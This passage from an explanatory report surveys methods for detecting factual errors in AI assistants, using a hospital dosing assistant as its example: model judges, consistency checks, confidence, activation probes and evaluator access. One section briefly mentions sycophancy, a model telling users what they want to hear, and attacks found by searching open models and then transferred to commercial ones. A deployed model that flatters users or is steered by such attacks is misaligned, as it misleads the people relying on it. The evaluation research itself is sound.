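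*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that comparing answers with references produces false alarms, because correct answers missing from the references get low scores. This can happen when a question has many right answers. For instance, a reference might list nausea as a side effect of a drug, while the assistant correctly answers dizziness.

An expert can judge questions that no list covers, such as whether a standard dose suits a patient with failing kidneys. But experts are slow and make mistakes. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) re-examined 100 quality-checked human annotations of scientific papers and found 26% of them wrong, often because the annotators had overlooked details. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked rules that a tool had inferred about computer programs and misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

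People judge answers better with the right documents in front of them. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers independently marked a model's answers to legal questions against the official answers and the relevant statutes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A pharmacist who marks dose answers with the formulary open works in similar conditions, at least for the simpler questions.

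### Model judges

Because experts are expensive, many testers have a model judge mark the answers. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies that used language models to test software, and distinguishes how an oracle reaches a verdict from what gives that verdict its authority. Saying that a model judged the answer explains only how the verdict was reached. If the judge compared the assistant's dose with the formulary, the hospital can cite the formulary when someone challenges the result, but if the judge relied on its training, the hospital can cite only another language model. Just over half of the studies used oracles that had no specification to rely on.

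Evaluators often retrieve relevant documents and give them to the judge. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.4 scored a student-policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2, using the same retrieved text as the assistant. The judge's scores for whether the text supported the answers averaged 1.67 and the human raters' averaged 1.63, with a kappa of 0.40. For whether the answers were correct, the averages were 1.44 and 1.24, with a kappa of 0.14. The judge was therefore better at comparing an answer with a text than at deciding whether the answer was right. An answer can agree perfectly with the retrieved text and still be dangerous, for example if the system retrieved the entry for the wrong drug.

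Other measurements vary widely:

- In *Beyond Case Law*, humans considered 28.0% of the answers wrong, and the judge rejected nearly all of these (27.1% of all answers). But it also rejected 10.8% of all answers that the humans considered right, often because they were correct but not specific enough. It therefore caught 97% of wrong answers and raised a false alarm on 15% of right ones.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a judge that made the opposite mistake. GPT-4o marked models' answers to a Polish legal examination and gave every one a higher score than the human committee did. It had the correct legal analysis but largely overlooked the weaknesses that the committee found.
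- In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge was right about 92% of the facts in short answers and 94% of those in long ones.
- A human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled decisions of the judge in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tested assistants on the EU's AI Act. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a judge that is wrong up to 6% of the time.

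Testers can have several language models judge the same answer. Testers of ordinary software have long used a similar method, comparing a program's output with that of a pseudo-oracle, Barr and colleagues' term for a second program written independently for the same task. The value of the comparison depends on that independence. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the judges may have learned the same error, such as a wrong dose.

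*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different judges tended to be wrong on the same cases. In one comparison, the middle verdict of three judges never beat the most accurate single judge and was up to 12.8 percentage points less accurate. The comparison favoured the single judge because the researchers chose it after seeing the results. Still, a hospital that adds a second and third judge should not expect them to remove most of the first one's errors.

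### Questions whose answers must agree

Testers can sometimes find an error without knowing the right answer. For example, a program that calculates e^x should give two numbers whose product is 1 when the inputs are 0.3 and −0.3. If the product is 2, at least one of the numbers is wrong. T. Y. Chen proposed this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. It relies on metamorphic relations, which are rules that connect the correct outputs for different inputs.

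Such relations don't have to involve arithmetic. Barr and colleagues describe tests that check whether a search engine returns consistent results for related searches. For the hospital, "does drug A interact with drug B?" should have the same answer as "does drug B interact with drug A?" The formulary's 2,000 drugs form 1,999,000 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes about 4 million questions, which would cost about $8,000 at a fifth of a cent each. Pharmacists would need to look only at pairs with conflicting answers.

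Every conflict proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong. If 40 of 1,000 separate pairs conflict, the assistant has made at least 40 errors. It may have made many more, because two wrong answers can agree. Suppose the correct dose is 15 mg per kilogram, so a child of 20 kg should get twice as much as a child of 10 kg. If the assistant answers 3,000 mg and 1,500 mg, its answers satisfy this relation, but both are ten times the correct dose.

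A relation can also be wrong. Many drugs have a maximum dose, so doubling a patient's weight does not always double the dose, and a tester who forgets this will get false alarms. Barr and colleagues consider finding good relations automatically the method's greatest difficulty. A model's answers also vary randomly, so two answers may conflict by chance. For programs with random outputs, testers can repeat each question and compare the results statistically. But this does not replace a reference, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

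### False alarms when errors are rare

A judge that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in 100,000 answers, and a judge catches 95% of errors but wrongly flags 2% of correct answers. The judge would flag 95 wrong answers and 1,998 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
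| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the judge's 2,093 flags (4.5%) are real errors. A tester who counted every flag as an error would report an error rate of 2.1%, 21 times the true rate.

The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* would do worse. In that study, 72% of its rejections were right, but that rate depended on 28% of the answers being wrong. If only 100 in 100,000 answers were wrong, it would flag about 97 of them along with 14,985 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of the answers it flagged would be wrong. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, where people confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that automated classifiers had flagged.

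A judge with many false alarms can still save a great deal of work. Pharmacists could review the 2,093 flagged answers in 70 hours, compared with 3,333 hours for all 100,000. The hospital could do the same with the 300,000 answers it needs to test its limit. The judge would flag about 6,000 of them, and pharmacists would need about 200 hours to review these instead of 10,000 hours to mark everything. If none of the flagged answers was dangerous, the upper limit on the rate would be

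3 / (0.95 × 300,000) ≈ 1.05 in 100,000

which is only slightly weaker than the result of marking every answer by hand.

This calculation depends on the judge catching 95% of dangerous errors. Measuring that rate requires a set of dangerous errors, and a random sample of answers would contain almost none. The hospital could plant some, for example by moving decimal points. If it planted 59 errors and the judge caught them all, the hospital could be 95% confident that the judge catches at least 95% of errors of that kind. The assistant's own errors may be harder to catch than a misplaced decimal point. The judge may have learned the same wrong dose, or it may check the dose against the standard entry without accounting for the patient's failing kidneys. If the judge caught only half of the real errors, the upper limit would be 2 in 100,000.

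### Correcting a test for the judge's mistakes

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how to use a judge's verdicts without having people review each flag. People and the judge both mark the same small set of answers. Comparing their marks gives estimates of t, the share of wrong answers the judge flags, and f, the share of correct answers it flags. The judge then marks a much larger set alone.

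If α is the highest acceptable error rate, an assistant exactly at that limit should have a flag rate of

α′ = f + (t − f) · α

An observed flag rate just below α′ is not enough to pass, because it could be due to luck or to poor estimates of t and f. Feng and colleagues therefore lower the threshold. For a 5% risk of passing an unacceptable assistant, the flag rate must be below

c = α′ − 1.645 · √( α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² · t(1 − t)/n_1 + (1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/n_0 )

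Here n_J is the number of answers that only the judge marked, and n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the set that people marked. The three terms under the root represent the uncertainty in the flag rate, in t and in f. With fewer human marks, the last two terms grow and the test becomes harder to pass.

Suppose the hospital wants to show that fewer than 5% of answers contain a false statement. Its pharmacists have marked 1,000 answers and found 34 with false statements. If t is about 95% and f about 2%, then α′ is 6.65%. With another 10,000 answers that only the judge marks, the threshold c is about 5.8%. Using the judge modestly raises the chance that an assistant with a true error rate of 3.4% passes, from about 79% with the pharmacists' 1,000 marks alone to about 88%.

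The method works badly when errors are rare. At a limit of 0.1%, α′ is 2.093%, while a perfect assistant would have a flag rate of 2%. The test has to detect a gap of 0.093 percentage points, so it needs a very precise estimate of f. With 1,000 correct answers marked by people, the standard error of f is 0.44 points, nearly five times the gap. Even if the judge marked an unlimited number of answers, the hospital would need about 61,000 human-marked answers for a perfect assistant to have an even chance of passing. Without the judge, about 3,000 human-marked answers with no errors would be enough. If pharmacists review every flag, the hospital avoids this problem because it doesn't need to estimate f.

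Feng and colleagues prove a condition under which their method is more likely than human marking alone to pass a good model. For the judge in this example, and an assistant with an error rate close to the limit, the condition holds only if that rate is above about 2.4%. They also prove that estimating t and f always makes the test weaker than knowing them exactly, a loss they call the "oracle gap". In their experiments, prediction-powered inference, an older method that combines human and judge marks without modelling the judge's errors separately, was usually more likely to pass a good model.

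Those experiments concerned toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, not facts. Feng and colleagues warn that their formulas may be imprecise for rare failures, and that any bias in the human marks will carry over to the result. The method assumes that t and f are the same in both sets of answers, so a hospital that measured t and f on answers about common antibiotics could not rely on those values for answers about rare cancer drugs.

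### Learning to detect errors from true statements

A developer might hope to train a detector that learns what truth looks like from a large collection of true statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study whether this could work in principle. They treat it as a game between a detector and an adversary:

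1. The adversary chooses a set K from a list of possible sets, L_1, L_2 and so on, which the detector can consult. K represents all true statements. The adversary also chooses a set G, which represents everything the model can write.
2. The adversary shows the detector the members of K one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. Every member must appear eventually.
3. After each example, the detector may check whether particular statements are in G. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that G contains something outside K.

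The detector succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on. Nobody tells it when it has reached that point.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with numbers. L_1 contains all whole numbers from 1, L_2 all multiples of 2, L_3 all multiples of 3, and so on. If K is L_2, a model that produces the multiples of 4 never errs, while one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because 3 and 9 are odd. L_1 contains every number, so no example can rule it out. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly state that no detector can succeed on this list. A detector that always assumes K consists of the multiples of the smallest number seen so far will succeed, because the smallest member of each set identifies it and the adversary must eventually show that member.

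A standard example from the study of language identification, which E. Mark Gold began in 1967, defeats every detector. In this example, the list contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers, and the model produces every number in that full set. The adversary shows the number 1 repeatedly. If K is {1}, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually report this. The adversary then shows 2 repeatedly until the detector reports a hallucination again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so K is the full set and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often.

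The mistake about the multiples doesn't affect the main theorem, which is that a detector can succeed on a list exactly when an algorithm can identify K from the same examples. An algorithm that has identified K can check the model's statements against it. Conversely, an algorithm can use a detector to identify K by treating each set on the list as if it were a model. The examples eventually rule out any set that lacks a true statement, and the detector rules out any set that contains a false one. The algorithm picks the first set that remains. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists allow identification, and Karbasi and colleagues consider such lists very limited.

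By contrast, a detector can succeed on any list if the adversary has to show it every possible statement, marked true or false. The detector reports a hallucination once it sees a statement marked false that the model can produce, and otherwise reports none. Any false statement the model can produce eventually appears with its label. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on expert feedback that includes wrong answers.

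The game leaves out much of what matters in practice. It has no prompts, every statement is clearly true or false, the examples contain no mistakes, and the detector has unlimited computing power. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make detection easier, so the negative result should also hold in practice. But the theorem assumes that the detector learns about K only from true examples and the list of possible sets, so it does not rule out a detector that can look up a dose in the formulary.

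The positive result is also weaker than it sounds, because success "in the limit" may take any amount of time. Until the relevant false statement appears, the detector reports that the model does not hallucinate, just as a tester would before asking the right question. The game also makes no distinction between a model with one false statement and a model with a million. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, and whether it could instead determine if the share of false statements exceeds a threshold, which is closer to what the hospital wants to know.

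## Repeated answers, stated confidence and internal signals

Checking an answer against something outside the model, whether a reference answer, an expert or a model judge, takes work to set up. Getting a warning from the model itself would take less. If the hospital's assistant gave a sign whenever it was about to state a wrong dose, pharmacists would need to check only the answers with that sign.

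### Asking the same question several times

A model tends to repeat its answer when it has learned a fact well, but its guesses often differ each time because the decoder is choosing among several tokens with similar probabilities. Asking the same question again may therefore expose a guess.

Potsawee Manakul and two colleagues turned this idea into a method called SelfCheckGPT in 2023 and tried it on biographies written by GPT-3. One version works as follows:

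1. The tester records the model's answer to a question.
2. The tester asks the same question several more times, with the decoder drawing at random.
3. A second, smaller model estimates the probability that each extra answer contradicts the first one.
4. The average of those probabilities is the score, and a high score suggests an error.

Suppose the assistant answers "300 mg", and five more runs give 300, 300, 300, 30 and 3,000 mg. The probability of contradiction should be close to 0 for the first three and close to 1 for the last two, so the score is about 0.4.

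Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, treats all the answers alike. A program sorts them into groups with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Suppose ten runs of the dose question produce "300 mg" five times, "300 milligrams per dose" twice, and "0.3 g", "30 mg" and "3,000 mg" once each. The first three wordings mean the same thing, so the groups have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and

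H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64

Ten answers with one meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten different doses would give ln 10, or about 2.3. If the program treated every wording as a separate answer, the result would be 1.36, and the assistant would look much less certain than it was. The method therefore depends on a program that can group 0.3 g and 300 mg as the same dose.

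The hospital can count answers this way with only black-box access. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, which requires grey-box access.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 error detectors on the same answers. The comparison covered 17 datasets, including trivia, mathematics, summaries and computer code, and four open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark the answers and left out abstentions. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gets 50 and a perfect detector 100.

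Averaged over the datasets, two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored between 59 and 72, depending on the model, and semantic entropy scored 58 to 62. On all four models, semantic entropy did worse than a detector that measured how similar the wording of the extra answers was. The set-up may partly explain its low scores, because Li and colleagues sampled only five extra answers per question and had to replace the usual program for comparing meanings.

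Even these scores are slightly inflated. After seeing the test results, the researchers decided whether a high or a low score should count as a warning, so a detector whose scores ran opposite to what was expected still got credit, and none of the published figures is below 50.

Asking again also takes time. On one model, checking 100 answers with SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy took about 440 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for the fastest detectors that needed no extra answers. The hospital could probably afford the extra answers, since generating five for each of its 10,000 daily queries would cost about $100 a day at a fifth of a cent per answer.

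### An experiment with 640 questions

In 2026, an engineer reported a much closer link between repeated answers and accuracy. The experiment used four commercial models: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. Half of its 640 questions asked for a sports league's total playing time in one season, which the models had to work out from the number of games and their length. The eight leagues ranged from the American National Football League to a Finnish women's basketball league. Each model answered the question five times per league, with web search on, and then repeated the whole set.

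This produced 64 groups of five answers. The engineer calculated the stability of each group as

stability = 1 − (standard deviation / mean)

and compared it with the group's average accuracy, where the accuracy of one answer is 1 minus its relative error. The R² between the two was 0.94, meaning that a straight line accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy.

Some groups were stable but wrong. ChatGPT-5-mini, for example, consistently assumed too many games for the Finnish league. The other 320 questions helped filter out such cases. With web search off, the engineer asked each model for the winning score in each league's final game in five different years. Dropping the 12 groups in which the model declined to answer this simpler question raised R² to 0.995.

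The engineer recommends a procedure with two steps:

1. Turn off web search and ask a simple question about the topic whose answer is easy to check. If the model can't answer, don't trust it on that topic.
2. If it can, turn web search on and ask the real question several times in separate conversations. The more the answers vary, the less accurate they are likely to be.

The figure of 0.995 is high partly because the two formulas are closely related. Suppose four of five answers are exactly right and the fifth is 30% too low. Average accuracy is then 94% and stability is about 86%. If the fifth answer is 60% too low, accuracy is 88% and stability is about 70%. Both measures fall as the one bad answer gets worse, so groups with a single bad answer lie near a line whatever the model or topic. The line is of little use for judging groups in which most answers share the same error.

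The 52 remaining groups are also far from independent. They all concern one question about eight leagues, and a league with poor records is likely to be difficult for all four models. The engineer developed the procedure on the first half of the data and tested it on the second, where its predictions of average accuracy were off by at most 3.6%. The second half included new runs and one new model but covered the same eight leagues, so the test doesn't show whether the pattern holds for other topics.

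Even if the eight leagues had been a random sample of topics and had all fitted the pattern, up to 31% of topics could still break it, according to the zero-failure formula. The engineer presents the work as exploratory. A hospital that wanted to rely on the procedure would have to test it on a large random sample of its own drugs, counting each drug once even if it asked about that drug many times.

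### Errors that repeat

Repeating a question can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the model has learned a dose for some drug that is ten times too high, ten runs may all give 3,000 mg instead of 300 mg. The semantic entropy is then 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, measured how often errors repeat, although in an old model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They asked the model roughly 2,000 factual questions from two datasets, then asked them again with the answer already begun by a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Depending on the phrase and the dataset, 83–90% of correct answers and 33–48% of wrong answers stayed the same.

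Such a check would let many errors through. In the harder dataset, 65.5% of the original answers were wrong. When the new answer began "I am not sure but it could be", 88% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones stayed the same, so about half of the answers that passed the check were wrong. In the easier dataset, 46% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 29% of those that passed. The check reduced the share of wrong answers in both datasets, but a nurse could not have trusted an answer just because it had passed.

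Newer models make fewer errors, but those that remain may be just as persistent, and results from Li and colleagues suggest that persistent errors are still a problem in more recent models. One of their datasets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, which a model may well have learned from its training text. The version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions scored between 83 and 92 on ordinary trivia questions, depending on the model, but only 66 or 67 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA scores are imprecise (for one model, the score is based on 154 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 76), but they were lower than the trivia scores for all four models.

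In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked four open models each trivia question 30 times and sorted the errors by how consistently they recurred. On some questions a model gave more than ten different answers, which any consistency method would detect. On others it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. In the worst cases the correct answer never appeared in 30 attempts, and asking 30 more times would probably not have helped.

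Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 100 dangerous doses in 100,000 answers, and repeats 40 of them when asked again. If the hospital flagged every answer that changed, it would catch 60 dangerous doses and miss 40, still 40 times its limit. If a tenth of the correct answers also changed, pharmacists would have to review nearly 10,000 false alarms.

### Stated confidence

A tester can also ask the model how confident it is, which takes one short extra reply. If the model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be correct.

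In practice, stated confidence provides little information, at least from small models. It had average scores of 58 to 64 in the comparison by Li and colleagues. SelfCheckGPT did clearly better on the two Llama models, but neither method was much better than guessing on the two Qwen models.

Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, had four small models answer multiple-choice medical questions. They then asked each model whether its answer was correct and how confident it was, from 1 to 10. Neither reply correlated strongly with whether the answer was right, although papers from 2022 had reported such a correlation. The models often failed to follow the instructions, so the researchers could use both replies for only 32–59% of the answers, depending on the model.

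The engineer's sports questions gave a similar result on larger commercial models. The R² between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.02, and one Gemini 3 Flash answer with a stated confidence of 90% was almost 30% off. However, most of the answers were nearly right, so there was little variation in accuracy for confidence to predict.

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence is more informative in larger models. Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, and stated confidence was the best of the four black-box detectors on five of them. It scored 80 on trivia questions and 73 on TruthfulQA, where the two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored 63 and 67. A hospital with a large model should therefore measure how informative the model's stated confidence is before dismissing it.

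Some providers also supply token probabilities, which give a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t ln p_t )

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the probability the model gave to token t. An answer whose tokens all had a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and less likely tokens raise it. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is about 1.4.

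Perplexity averaged 65 to 73 across the four smaller models. A related method prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "False" instead of the reply. It averaged 67 to 72, well above stated confidence, so the probabilities evidently contain information that is missing from the model's written self-assessment.

A high probability means only that the model was likely to write those tokens. A misconception that appears often in the training text can therefore be a very probable answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity scored 91 on trivia questions but 62 on TruthfulQA.

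### What white-box access could add

Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of questions can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Questions can prove that a failure exists, while understanding the model's computations could also provide evidence that a certain kind of failure is absent.

One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can only compare the answers the model gives to liberal and conservative users. A tester with white-box access can train a classifier to tell from the model's activations which kind of user is asking. If no classifier can do this, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics.

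The hospital's provider could use the same reasoning to look for errors. Suppose a nurse mentions a child's failing kidneys and asks for a dose three messages later. If no classifier could detect the kidney failure in the model's activations at that point, the dose could hardly reflect the condition.

White-box access also allows a more efficient search for failures than trying inputs blindly. A program can calculate how a small change to the model's input would affect its output, and follow the changes that make a bad output more likely. This is harder for text than for images because a program can't change a word by a small amount, but Casper and colleagues describe several workarounds. Some of the most effective attacks on commercial models came from running such a search on an open model and then trying the results on the commercial one.

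Most of the evidence from Casper and colleagues concerns failures that a tester can recognize on sight, such as instructions for a crime, but a tester still needs a source of correct answers to detect a factual error. They acknowledge that researchers have analysed models thoroughly only on simple tasks. Analysing the model alone would also miss errors caused by the documents and filters used with it.

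### Reading correctness from activations

The most common white-box error detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one, researchers have the model answer many questions with known answers. They record its activations at a chosen layer and token, and train the probe to predict whether each answer was right. The probe can score new answers without a reference answer.

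Orgad and colleagues found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token's activations it uses. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the activations at "Hartford" are more informative than those at the end. On trivia questions answered by the open model Mistral 7B Instruct, a probe scored 85 at the answer tokens and 71 at the last token. The best method using only token probabilities scored 75.

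They also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers a model had given to each question. For several kinds of error this raised accuracy substantially, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. Accuracy rose even on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. The activations sometimes distinguished the right answer even though the model rarely produced it, so a probe can catch some errors that consistency methods miss.

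Persistent errors are difficult for probes too. The researchers trained separate probes to predict, from a single answer, which type of error the model was prone to make on a question. The probes scored 84 to 90 at recognizing questions to which the model would give many different answers, but only 59 to 67 at recognizing those to which it would repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues obtained better results on TruthfulQA with a probe called SAPLMA, which scored 75 to 86 depending on the model.

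Their comparison also shows how much the type of access matters on the same answers. The table gives the highest average score that any detector with each type of access achieved:

| Model | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.3 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | 71.8 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7 | 70.6 | 75.7 |

The best white-box detector led the best black-box one by 6 to 13 points. But white-box access alone did not guarantee better detection. The average over all eight white-box detectors was between 65 and 69, and on Llama 3.2 3B it was slightly below the black-box average. One white-box method, which looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation, averaged only 57 on that model.

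The table also overstates the advantage of access to activations. Li and colleagues trained the leading probes on 60% of the answers in each dataset and tested them on another 20%, so the probes had already seen marked answers to similar questions, thousands of them in the larger datasets. The black-box detectors had no such training, so some of the gap may come from the marked answers rather than the activations.

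Ermilova and colleagues used activations differently. They compared each small model's answers with those of a much larger "expert" model, token by token. From the small model's activations, they learned to estimate how likely the expert was to have written the same token in the same position. They combined these estimates with token probabilities and entropies into 15 indicators, and trained a classifier on the indicators to predict whether an answer was correct. Once trained, the classifier no longer needs the expert.

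Matching tokens by position is crude, because one extra word at the start of a correct answer can shift every later token out of place. The researchers call the correctness of a single token ill-defined. In their medical tests, a simple classifier using all 15 indicators had a balanced accuracy of 66–84%, depending on the model, and 72–73% for the two largest models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers that the classifier passes and the share of wrong answers that it flags.

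A detector that correctly classified 72% of dangerous answers and 72% of safe ones would be of little use to the hospital, because dangerous doses are rare. If 100 in 100,000 answers gave a dangerous dose, the detector would miss 28 of them and flag about 28,000 safe answers.

The method also can't score many rare medical terms, where the hospital most needs it, because Ermilova and colleagues could make their estimates only for tokens that appeared at least 1,000 times in their data. An answer about a rarely used drug may well contain such unscored tokens. For MedGemma, a model trained on medical material, adding the new indicators to the standard ones brought a statistically significant improvement only when the researchers limited the training data to answers in which they could score more than 85% of the tokens.

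### Probes on unfamiliar questions

A probe may learn to recognize something that merely accompanies errors in its training data. Dubanowska and colleagues found a clear case in RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting answers that are unfaithful to a supplied document. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarizing text, and writing descriptions from structured data. Llama 2 7B made errors in 86% of its descriptions but in about half of its answers and summaries.

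The researchers built a deliberately naive classifier that predicted an error for every description and for nothing else. It scored 71. ReDeEP, one of the leading white-box detectors, scored 73 or 75 depending on the version, and SAPLMA scored 70. On the descriptions alone, one version of ReDeEP scored 40, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also trained a probe to recognize the description task from the model's activations, and it was right every time. A detector trained on the whole dataset could therefore do well by recognizing the type of task, even if it could barely tell faithful answers from unfaithful ones.

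Dubanowska and colleagues then trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading questions. All five scored between 48 and 55. SAPLMA scored 55, although it had the highest average score on two of the four models in the later comparison by Li and colleagues. The difference is probably due largely to SAPLMA's training, since Li and colleagues trained and tested it on the same datasets.

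Orgad and colleagues tested probes across ten datasets and reached a milder conclusion. Most of their probes did better than guessing on new datasets, but they rarely beat a simple method based on token probabilities, which needs no training. The exceptions were cases where the training and test datasets required similar skills. For example, a probe trained on one set of factual questions could work on another, but it helped little in judging the tone of film reviews.

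The detailed results in the paper by Ermilova and colleagues are mixed, although the abstract describes their detectors as transferable across domains. Replacing one standard indicator with one of their own improved the score in 25 of 49 combinations of training and test data, about the rate expected by chance. Each new domain or model also requires new token estimates.

A probe trained on questions about drug doses might therefore also work for drugs outside its training data, since the questions call for similar knowledge, but this would have to be tested. If the assistant often errs on long questions about children, the probe might have learned to flag those instead, and would then miss an error in a short question about an adult.

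Finding enough errors to train on would also be difficult. An assistant that met the hospital's limit would make about three dangerous errors in 300,000 answers, far too few to train a classifier. The hospital could plant false doses to test a model judge, because the judge reads only the text. But a probe has to learn from a model's activations while the model makes its own mistakes, and these may differ from its activations when it reads someone else's mistakes. The developer could train the probe on less serious errors, which are more common, but would then have to show that it also detects the dangerous ones.

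### Access for outside evaluators

The hospital can't build a probe for a model it reaches only over a network. The provider could build one or let an outside evaluator do it. Developers worry that evaluators might leak a model's weights, so Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. An evaluator could send an analysis program to the developer, which would run it on the model and return only the results. Evaluators who need fuller access could work at the developer's offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, which financial auditors already follow, would add legal protection.

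Two leading developers gave outsiders more access in late 2026. Anthropic said in its October post *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

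Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, so a hospital would need to confirm that the scope includes factual accuracy before relying on the arrangement. Even an evaluator with full access to the weights would need a formulary to check the assistant's doses.

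## How other safety-critical components are assured through anomaly registries

Like the hospital, makers of medical devices and aircraft have long relied on parts that they did not develop and cannot test exhaustively, such as processors and operating systems. One way they manage the risk is to find out what others already know to be wrong with each part. An anomaly is a known departure of a component from its specified or expected behaviour, and an anomaly registry is a maintained list of a component's anomalies, organised by version. Suppliers publish such lists under names including bug lists, release notes and errata sheets.

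### Responsibility for somebody else's component

An off-the-shelf component is a part made for general use that a manufacturer builds into a product without having controlled the part's development. For example, a company that makes patient monitors usually buys an operating system instead of writing one. According to FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), the company gives up control over how the software is developed and maintained but remains responsible for the safety of the device. Similarly, *ARP7495 Methods to Address Specific Issues Related to COTS Electronic Components*, from the engineering standards body SAE, says that companies that build bought-in parts into aircraft systems often have little or no design data for them but must still ensure that the system is airworthy.

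A general-purpose part may be poorly suited to a safety-critical product. The FDA notes that developers usually design operating systems for offices and homes, where people tolerate more failures, and that features a medical device never uses make errors more likely. Suppliers may also refuse responsibility for safety-critical uses. Intel's *60- and 66-MHz Pentium Processor Specification Update* (1997) states that the company's products are not intended for medical or life-saving applications.

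Testing alone can't establish that a complex chip is free of errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* describes verifying every possible configuration of such a chip as impractical. When engineers built the same functions from separate chips, they could measure the signals passing between them. When one chip contains all the functions, they can't reach those connections and have to judge the chip largely from the outside.

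A component's supplier and its other customers have usually run it for far longer than any one buyer can. An anomaly registry lets the buyer use what they have found.

### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The definition, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, covers generally available software not developed for use in the medical device. It also covers existing software without adequate records of its development, which can include a manufacturer's own old code. A 2015 amendment added that a whole medical device software system cannot count as SOUP, so a manufacturer cannot use the label to excuse missing records for its entire product.

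Clause 7.1.3 of the standard requires manufacturers to evaluate published anomaly lists for SOUP whose failure could contribute to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must examine the supplier's list for the version in the device and determine whether any known anomaly could lead to harm.

A manufacturer first needs to know exactly what it has bought. The Johner Institute recommends recording each component's name, version and maker, what the device needs from it, the memory and other resources it requires, and where its maker publishes bug reports. For an operating system, the manufacturer has to specify and test only the functions the device relies on, such as saving files or running several tasks at once. This also makes the anomaly list easier to assess, because faults in functions the device doesn't use, such as printing, rarely affect it.

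After the device goes on sale, manufacturers still have to follow customer complaints, suppliers' release notes and reports of problems from other companies, which the FDA collects in a public database called MAUDE. If a new anomaly affects the device, the manufacturer may install a corrected version, switch to another component, disable a function, tell users how to work around the problem or, at worst, tell them to stop using the device.

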